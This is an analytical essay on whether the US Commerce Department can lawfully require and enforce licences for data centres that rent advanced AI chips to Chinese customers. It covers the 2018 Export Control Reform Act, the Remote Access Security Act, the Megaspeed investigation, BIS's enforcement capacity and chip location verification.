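The Commerce Department almost certainly has the power to require a licence for chips being shipped to a data centre that will serve Chinese customers. It has a decent argument for requiring one when a data centre that already owns its chips takes on a Chinese customer, and a much weaker one when the chips were serving that customer before the rule existed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department's main source of authority over exports, covers moving goods, software and technology or changing their use, and it doesn't mention renting out computing power.

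### What the 2018 Act covers

The Export Control Reform Act lets the government regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items", which it defines as commodities, software and technology. A chip is a commodity, but an hour of computing on that chip isn't obviously any of the three.

Under Congress's definition, an export "includes" sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country, so other activities might count too. A government lawyer could argue that letting an engineer in Beijing use a chip in Virginia is also an export. That would be a stretch, because in both listed cases something passes to a recipient, and BIS itself rejected that reading for years.

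The Act's definition of an in-country transfer, which matches the one in the EAR, is more useful to BIS because it doesn't require the chip to move.

The Act also covers some services, because it separately lets the government regulate what "United States persons" do anywhere in the world in connection with missiles, with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or with foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS could use this power to stop an American cloud company from knowingly running software for a Chinese spy agency.

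This power is much less useful against ordinary rentals. The Malaysian-owned operator outside Kuala Lumpur isn't a US person, and neither is an American cloud company's subsidiary if it is organised under Malaysian law. Congress included American-controlled foreign subsidiaries in the Act's boycott provisions, so it probably left them out here on purpose. A Chinese retailer's chatbot also has no obvious connection with weapons or spying.

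The Commerce Secretary's more detailed powers fit the November rule better. The Secretary can list end uses that threaten national security, restrict exports for those uses, and set licence conditions that bind both foreign and American companies. The Secretary can also take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, but that clause only helps with controls that Congress authorised elsewhere.

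### The advisory opinions

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider wasn't sending the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality, and it wasn't the exporter of the results they obtained.

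Even under the letter, a provider that sent a customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would be exporting them. An American provider would need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist with certain missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. BIS also warned that its answer depended on the facts the company had described.

One of the company's questions was about License Exception APP, a standing permission for exporting computers. Its terms barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, even over a network. BIS answered that these terms still applied when the buyer used the machine to provide a cloud service, although the service itself was outside the regulations. It made an exception for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a user was on. BIS therefore accepted in this letter that the terms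 of an export could restrict who used the machine remotely, and the November rule relies on much the same idea.

BIS issued two more opinions. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes one from 2011, under which a cloud provider did not need an export licence to give its foreign IT staff access to customers' controlled data. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to software, concluding that a foreigner who uses a program on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export of that program.

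None of the three letters deals with in-country transfers. In 2008, the company asked whether a service was subject to the regulations and who counted as an exporter, not whether a new customer could change the end use of a machine already abroad. Congress didn't add its definition of in-country transfer to the Act until 2018. BIS can therefore say that it had never formally addressed the question before the November rule, although operators had good reason to think the 2009 letter covered them.

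### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 the same month. The full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June 2026, Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the text to a larger House measure, which would have given it another way through Congress. The Senate version was still in committee that summer, and no Senate vote had been reported by early December.

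The House bill would add remote access to the activities the government can license, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item that is under US jurisdiction and in a different location from that person. The access must be at least negligent, and the Commerce Secretary must determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* infers from this last condition that some cloud services may not be covered. BIS would still have to write regulations before anyone needed a licence.

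The Senate version is narrower, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains. The two bills compare with the November rule as follows:

| | House bill | Senate bill | November rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What BIS could license | Remote access itself | Remote access itself | Shipping chips or changing their use |
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List | Advanced AI chips and related items |
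| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Covered companies' |
| Type of service | Apparently any, including finished software used online | Rented infrastructure only | Any that provides enough computing power |
| Chips in the United States | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |

IAPS thinks the Senate version would leave a gap because it covers customers that rent bare machines, but a Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider supplies more of the software. The House version is so broad that it could give BIS power over foreigners' online use of American AI models, which goes well beyond the rented chips that prompted the bill.

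### What the bill implies about existing law

Critics of the rule can argue that Congress wouldn't need this bill if BIS already had the power. They can quote McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, who said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on chips remotely. The quote is awkward for BIS because McCormick wants stricter controls.

John Moolenaar described the same bill differently, saying it "makes it clear" that cloud computing is subject to export control law. Congress does sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about what an existing one means. American courts also give little weight to what later members of Congress say about an earlier statute, especially when they are discussing a bill that hasn't become law. McCormick, for example, joined the Senate in 2025, seven years after Congress passed the Act.

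A better reply is that the bill and the rule regulate different things. Even if McCormick is right that BIS can't license remote access, it may still be able to license the shipment of the chips that make that access possible. Members of IST's working group thought BIS could attach access limits to exports for overseas data centres, but they saw harder questions of jurisdiction when foreign users access chips inside the United States. BIS already attaches access limits to its licences for H200 sales to China.

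The critics' inference therefore matters most where BIS tries to control a rental without any shipment or change of use to license.

### Chips not yet shipped

If a Taiwanese manufacturer is about to ship chips to Osaka for a developer in Beijing, the government has a reexport to license and a known end use to object to. The Act lets the government regulate reexports by foreign as well as American companies, and lets the Secretary restrict them according to end use.

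Every end-use control depends on what will be done with the item after it is shipped. BIS can require a licence for an ordinary machine tool because the buyer will use it to make missiles, and it doesn't need any power over the missile factory to do so. The same reasoning answers a criticism that could be made of BIS here, that it is regulating a service in disguise because it would have no objection to the shipment if the operator had only Japanese customers.

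The manufacturer could also argue that the United States has no authority over a chip made in Taiwan. It would then be challenging the foreign direct product rule, which BIS relies on for most of its controls on advanced AI chips, rather than the control of remote access specifically.

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil raises even less doubt about BIS's powers, because requiring a licence for goods going to a particular country is one of the most traditional forms of export control.

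### Chips whose owner takes on a Chinese customer

If the chips are already in Osaka and the operator rents some of them to the developer in Beijing instead of to a Japanese carmaker, BIS treats the rental as an in-country transfer.

The operator can reasonably answer that it bought the chips to rent them out and is still doing so. On this view, the operator is the end user and cloud computing is the end use, so a new customer does not change the end use. BIS seemed to share this view for years, since it never required a licence when a cloud company changed customers.

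BIS has the stronger argument on the Act's wording. In ordinary English, a chip that simulated car crashes in October and trains a Chinese company's language model in November has a new use. The Act also directs the government to apply its controls regardless of the type of contract or business arrangement, so it shouldn't matter that the new use comes about through a rental.

The outcome of a close case could depend on the original paperwork. If the operator told its supplier that the chips were for a Japanese carmaker, use by a Beijing developer is an obvious change. If it wrote "cloud services for commercial customers", the Beijing developer arguably fits the description, and BIS would have to show that the actual use can change even when a general description still covers it.

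### Chips that already had a Chinese customer

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are a harder case for BIS. Suppose they arrived in 2025 and the rental contract runs until 2030. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed the law, but the end use and end user stayed the same because the same company was still using the same chips in the same building.

BIS could argue that the end use changes with each new project, for example when INF Tech finishes a financial model and starts on a scientific one. Under that reading, almost any new program on a rented chip would be an in-country transfer, which Congress is unlikely to have meant. A renewal of the contract in 2030, or an order for more chips, would give BIS a much better opportunity to act.

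The wording of the rule suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised the doubt about its legal power. It backs the 90-day deadline for existing rentals with a threat to restrict future exports, which it clearly has the authority to do. An operator that ignored the deadline might have a good defence against a fine but still be unable to buy more American chips.

The Remote Access Security Act would largely solve this problem, because BIS could then license the continuing access even without a shipment or a change of use.

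### The claims about earlier rentals

BIS might also be able to reach existing rentals by arguing that some of them were never lawful. The EAR forbids anyone to use, store or service an item knowing that someone exported it in violation of the regulations, so if the original shipment was illegal, BIS doesn't need to rely on a later change of use. Much of this argument depends on the rule's assertions about past data centre deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

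Hogan Lovells notes that in May 2026 BIS temporarily allowed data centres to keep using chips they had received without a required licence. BIS could withdraw that allowance, which would leave an operator whose chips it considers unlawfully shipped in a much worse position than one whose chips arrived legally.

The headquarters requirement of November 2023 is a possible basis for such a claim. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the requirement as covering exports "to entities" headquartered in China and the other listed places, but in the November rule it wrote "for entities." BIS has used both words before, so the difference may mean nothing. But if an operator bought a cluster to fill one Chinese company's order, BIS could argue that the chips were exported "for" that company.

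Operators can point out that BIS had told the industry since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was outside the regulations. In the rule itself, BIS calls the control on data centres "new" and an extension of existing controls, which suggests that the old rules did not already cover the same activity. They can also argue that courts don't normally let an agency punish a company without fair notice of what the law required, or make a rule retroactive without clear permission from Congress.

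These replies are stronger for some operators than for others. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 described a provider whose customers shared machines and who couldn't see what those customers were running. An operator that buys 2,300 chips for one customer and reserves them for five years is closer to leasing out the hardware. BIS would probably struggle to penalise a company for openly renting out shared capacity in 2025, but it might succeed against one that had built a cluster to order.

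### What a court could review

Companies that object to a federal regulation usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The U.S. Code exempts BIS's work under the 2018 Act from most of that law. BIS therefore didn't have to ask for comments before issuing the rule and doesn't have to answer the ones it receives by January.

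The exemption also rules out the usual claim that a regulation is "arbitrary and capricious". This makes some of the rule's least explained features among the hardest to challenge. A Brazilian data centre company can't use that claim to make BIS explain why Brazil is on the list, and an operator can't use it to attack the threshold of 12 million TPP.

Congress has long protected export controls in this way. According to the National Academies, the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute of its time to exempt the Commerce Department's decisions from this kind of judicial review. Under the 2018 Act, the president must notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations and explain why, but this requirement gives companies no grounds to sue.

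A company can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers under the Act. The second argument rarely works. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Entity List designation of Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang that said the Act didn't allow BIS to list it over alleged human rights abuses. The court held that a plausible reading of the Act in the company's favour wasn't enough to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers.

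By that standard, a challenge over chips not yet shipped would almost certainly fail. A challenge over a new Chinese customer would probably fail too, because the definition of in-country transfer gives BIS at least a respectable argument. An operator whose chips and customer haven't changed since 2025 would have the best chance, but BIS would first have to take action against it that a court could set aside.

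A penalty would be the clearest example. The exemption doesn't fully apply to penalties, and a company facing one is entitled to a hearing. It could then argue that the old regulations didn't cover its rental, which is easier than showing that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. If the case reached court, judges might also be less willing than they once were to accept BIS's interpretation. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. However, it based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, so the effect on export controls is unsettled.

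No lawsuit against the November rule had been reported by early December 2026. Existing operators have until February to get their licences and may prefer to wait for BIS's decisions before suing. They also have to keep buying chips, and few companies want to sue the agency that reviews their licence applications.

In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its AI models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access, although IAPS considers it unclear whether the order covered people who only used the models online, or whether the department had the power to restrict such use.

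## Whether the rule can be enforced

BIS can probably enforce the rule against large operators that want to keep buying American chips. It will have more trouble with operators that hide who their customers are, or that already have all the chips they need.

### What BIS has to establish

Suppose BIS suspects that a Taiwanese manufacturer shipped 2,000 H100s to the Osaka operator for a Chinese developer without a licence. To penalise the manufacturer, BIS has to show that the developer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, that the developer gets more than 12 million TPP, and that the manufacturer knew this when it shipped the chips. If the chips are in two buildings, BIS may also have to show that the sites are linked. Different companies hold the evidence for these points.

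| | Data centre operator | Chip maker or server supplier | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the customer | Contracts, payments and what the customer discloses | Usually only what the operator passes on | Intelligence and other governments' records |
| How much computing it gets | The exact number of chips and hours | The size of the order | Licence applications; otherwise it has to ask |
| Whether sites are linked | Its own network, but not what a customer connects elsewhere | The networking equipment it sold | Technical plans, if it can get them |
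| What the supplier knew | What it told the supplier | Its own emails and sales records | Those records, if it can get them |

The operator knows the most about how the servers are used, and the amount of computing is the easiest thing for it to track because it bills customers for it. A co-location landlord knows much less, since it may see only locked cabinets and an electricity meter. Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers rather than to data centres, so it can be two or three contracts away from the developer.

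The main difficulty for everyone is establishing who owns a customer. Singaporean companies have to record who controls them in a register that the authorities can inspect but a supplier in Taiwan cannot. Suppliers mostly have to rely on questionnaires, commercial databases and the customer's word.

BIS can enforce the rule more easily in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A supplier to a non-American operator there needs a licence regardless of what the supplier knows, so BIS can ask about the customers before the chips leave the factory. If someone ships without a licence, BIS only has to show where the chips went and that no exemption applied. BIS can therefore rely on the five-country requirement for much of its enforcement of the remote access control in South-East Asia, where most of the known Chinese rentals are. The requirement doesn't help with Japan, or with chips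 that operators installed before November.

### Where the checks can fail

Intermediaries are the most common problem. If a Japanese reseller buys access from the operator and sells it to a Chinese developer, the operator can truthfully say that its customer is Japanese, and the supplier may never learn about the developer.

A customer can also conceal its ownership, in which case the records at every level agree with each other but are wrong. Even a careful operator may miss this, and one that wants to keep the contract has little reason to investigate thoroughly.

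Finally, a developer can split its demand among several operators, none of which sees the total. This matters less for the largest customers. Tencent, for example, would need at least 45 unlinked data centres to rent its 15,000 Blackwell chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Smaller developers would lose less by splitting their demand.

### What Megaspeed did and what officials suspect

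Megaspeed's case involves both intermediaries and doubts about control. Before 19 November 2026, the company needed no licence to rent computing power to Chinese customers, provided it had acquired its chips lawfully. Some of the chips are suspected to have gone on to China, which would have been illegal even before that date.

The amounts are uncertain. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia. The Information puts the resulting chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. The two figures may measure different things, and neither shows how many chips physically reached China.

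Washington and Singapore published separate accounts of their investigations in November. The American one is a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The Singaporean one is the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Together with BIS's later announcement of the Entity List additions, they give this sequence:

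| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS checks the company in Singapore and interviews Huang |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence against Huang over the declarations |
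| 23 November 2026 | BIS announces the Entity List additions |

Singapore's police mainly wanted to know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. They couldn't determine this from Singaporean paperwork, so they asked the United States and the destination countries for information.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the American server maker Supermicro gave only limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with American officials in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but by November 2026 it had received little information or help. The joint American statement, issued four days after Singapore's, doesn't address the complaint.

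The two governments also describe the June 2025 check differently. The US Departments of Commerce and Justice call it an "enforcement action" that American agents carried out with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore calls it a voluntary check and says this was how it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the two governments had been investigating Megaspeed separately for months. Neither has published what the check found. Because the servers had gone to Malaysia, a visit to the company in Singapore couldn't by itself establish where they were.

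Singapore's police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned the passport they had impounded, and barred her from re-entering the country. Reaching that conclusion took them a year, with powers that no chip supplier has, so a supplier that sends a new customer a form asking who controls it shouldn't expect to do better.

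### What remains unproved

No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. The company says its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that Huang left on 30 August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The US criminal investigation and Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and six people are both still open. None of the six has been in Singapore since the Singapore investigation began.

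Malaysia's trade ministry has been working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, re-exported any of the chips it imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. An honest audit would do much to settle whether chips were diverted, but it wouldn't establish who controlled the company or who was using the chips.

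The Entity List additions don't settle the matter either. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS based them on the risk of diversion and did not state that any diversion had occurred. BIS also gave "7Road International" as an alias for Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies, and 7Road is the name of a games company from Shenzhen. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, its purchases of advanced chips needed licences under the headquarters requirement, but the alias doesn't prove who the parent was.

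An export violation wouldn't depend on the espionage allegations against Huang. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, Reuters has been unable to verify the press reports, and Beijing denies that she is a spy.

### How long it took

The Entity List additions came at least 22 months after the American investigation opened and 17 months after the check in Singapore. Investigators sometimes delay a public measure to protect a criminal case, but that is a weaker reason here because Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025.

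Nvidia's "no sell" list limited the damage from direct sales, but Megaspeed kept whatever chips it already had, and other suppliers had no public listing to warn them. If an investigation of a remote rental takes as long as Megaspeed's, the customer could train several models before it ends. Licensing chips before shipment is therefore likely to achieve more than punishing companies afterwards.

### BIS's staff, budget and overseas officers

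BIS is a small agency for the work the rule requires. It had roughly 500 to 600 employees in the mid-2020s and a budget of about $191 million in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. That budget covers all of its export controls, including those on machine tools and aircraft parts. The administration asked for a large increase for 2026, mostly for enforcement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only about a dozen export control officers abroad. In 2023, one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. Officers also travel from Washington to inspect goods, and in the 2023 fiscal year BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, across all kinds of goods.

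Those numbers look less discouraging compared with the number of data centres. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, so visiting each one annually would use about 8 per cent of the 2023 total. BIS could make far fewer visits by concentrating on the sites with thousands of advanced chips. The visits would need the host government's cooperation, but BIS has been able to press for it since October 2022. If a government keeps preventing checks, BIS can restrict the companies it could not inspect and eventually add them to the Entity List.

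A site visit can confirm that a chip with a given serial number is in its rack, but not whose engineers are logged in. To find that out, officials need contracts, payment records and usage logs, and staff who can interpret them. BIS will also have to process a new stream of licence applications from five countries at the same time.

The recent record on smuggling is better than the Megaspeed case suggests. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice count 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They also report an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties for all export control cases compared with the Biden administration. But charges aren't convictions, and a smuggling case depends on where a chip went. Prosecutors have no comparable experience with section 744.24, which is a few weeks old.

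### Penalties on foreign operators

In principle, BIS can punish a Malaysian operator much as it would an American one. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison sentences of up to 20 years. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in goods subject to the EAR.

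BIS may have trouble collecting a fine. Applied Materials and Bosch paid theirs, but both have large businesses in the United States. An operator with no American assets could ignore the fine, and its managers could avoid countries likely to extradite them. It is also unclear how BIS would calculate a fine of twice the transaction's value for a rental, since the transaction could mean the rental contract or the chips themselves.

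Host governments may not help enforce the rule. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud in buying servers. But an operator that told its supplier the truth and then rented the servers to a Chinese company without an American licence might not have broken any Singaporean law.

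The main penalty is losing access to American technology. The Megaspeed companies now need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume against granting one. Malaysia then added to the effect of the listing by advising its data centres not to host the companies.

Shilov (2026) warns in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker processors despite being listed. This is probably because the foreign direct product rule makes advanced AI chips subject to the EAR wherever they are made, but doesn't cover every weaker chip made abroad. Listing a company also doesn't disable the chips it already has, so it is a weak threat to an operator that doesn't need more.

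### Checking where chips are

The Associated Press mentions Senate proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips. The best-known bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before export and exporters to report signs of diversion.

The usual method measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

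maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres, so it could be in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, couldn't reply over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be slow, but a chip can't appear closer than it is unless someone has copied its key or found another flaw.

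Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in. Customers who want to hide a chip's location are unlikely to install it. Making the software compulsory would hurt Nvidia's business, since Chinese regulators had already questioned the company in July 2025 about possible tracking features and "backdoors" in its H20 chips.

In the Megaspeed investigation, location checks could have shown officials within days whether the servers were still in Malaysia, which three governments were still trying to establish in November 2026. But these checks would do almost nothing to enforce the control on remote access, because a chip in Johor that a Chinese developer rents remotely is still at the location listed in its paperwork.

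To enforce section 744.24, BIS needs information about customers. It could get some by requiring operators to check customers in ways like those in the January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200 sales. Paying informants might help too. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, another 2025 bill, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that their information leads to. A salesperson or network engineer at the operator may well know who the customer really is, even if the contract doesn't include that information.

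### Easy to find, hard to see into

Optimists about enforcement point out that large AI data centres are hard to hide. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia need about 1.8 kilowatts each, or about 65 megawatts in total, not counting cooling. A site that size needs a grid connection, planning permission and a lot of cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images. Only a few companies make the chips, and only a few dozen operators in the region buy them by the thousand.

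Sceptics answer that the rule depends on who the customer is, which nobody can tell from outside the data centre. A customer at the threshold uses about 1 megawatt if it rents H100s, or about 0.6 megawatts if it rents B200s. That is about 1 per cent or less of the electricity used by a 100-megawatt data centre.

Both are right about different kinds of customer. ByteDance can't easily conceal a rental of 36,000 chips, because bankers, suppliers, competitors and journalists take an interest in contracts that large. A start-up with 1,000 chips and a plausible Singaporean parent could go unnoticed for years. BIS can probably control the rentals that supply most of the computing power, but it is unlikely to find every customer just over the threshold. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a small cluster can do, and a thousand H100s could train a model like Kimi K2 in about three months.

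### What to look for by mid-2027

Existing operators must apply for licences early enough to get a decision by 17 February 2027, and those applications will be the first useful evidence of whether the rule can be enforced. The three rentals with published chip counts come to about 133,000 H100-equivalents, and most estimates for all such rentals are near a million. If the applications cover several hundred thousand, operators are mostly declaring their Chinese customers. If they cover fewer than 133,000, the customers have either left or started concealing their rentals. BIS keeps individual applications confidential, so outsiders can make this comparison only if BIS or Congress releases totals.

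Rental prices could help distinguish those two explanations. If Chinese customers have really left, Asian operators should have empty capacity and falling prices, as they did in late November. Full data centres with few declared Chinese customers would suggest that Chinese companies were still renting servers without being declared, unless American or local companies had visibly replaced them.

Other signs of failure would be:

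- many contracts just below 12 million TPP, especially if they began after November 2026
- large orders from new operators with no obvious local customers, in countries outside the five
- an operator that misses the February deadline and still gets its next shipment of advanced chips

If BIS penalized an operator for an undeclared rental without alleging smuggling, that would be strong evidence that it can enforce the new control. The lack of such a penalty by mid-2027 would be little evidence that it can't, given how long the Megaspeed investigation has taken. BIS could act much sooner by refusing to license an operator's next order, and other operators would probably hear about the refusal even if BIS didn't announce it.

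The Megaspeed investigations may also show by then whether any chips are missing. If the audit and Malaysian customs records account for nearly all of them, the case was mostly about rentals and ownership. If thousands are missing, better customer checks at data centres wouldn't have been enough, and the argument for compulsory location checks will be much stronger.
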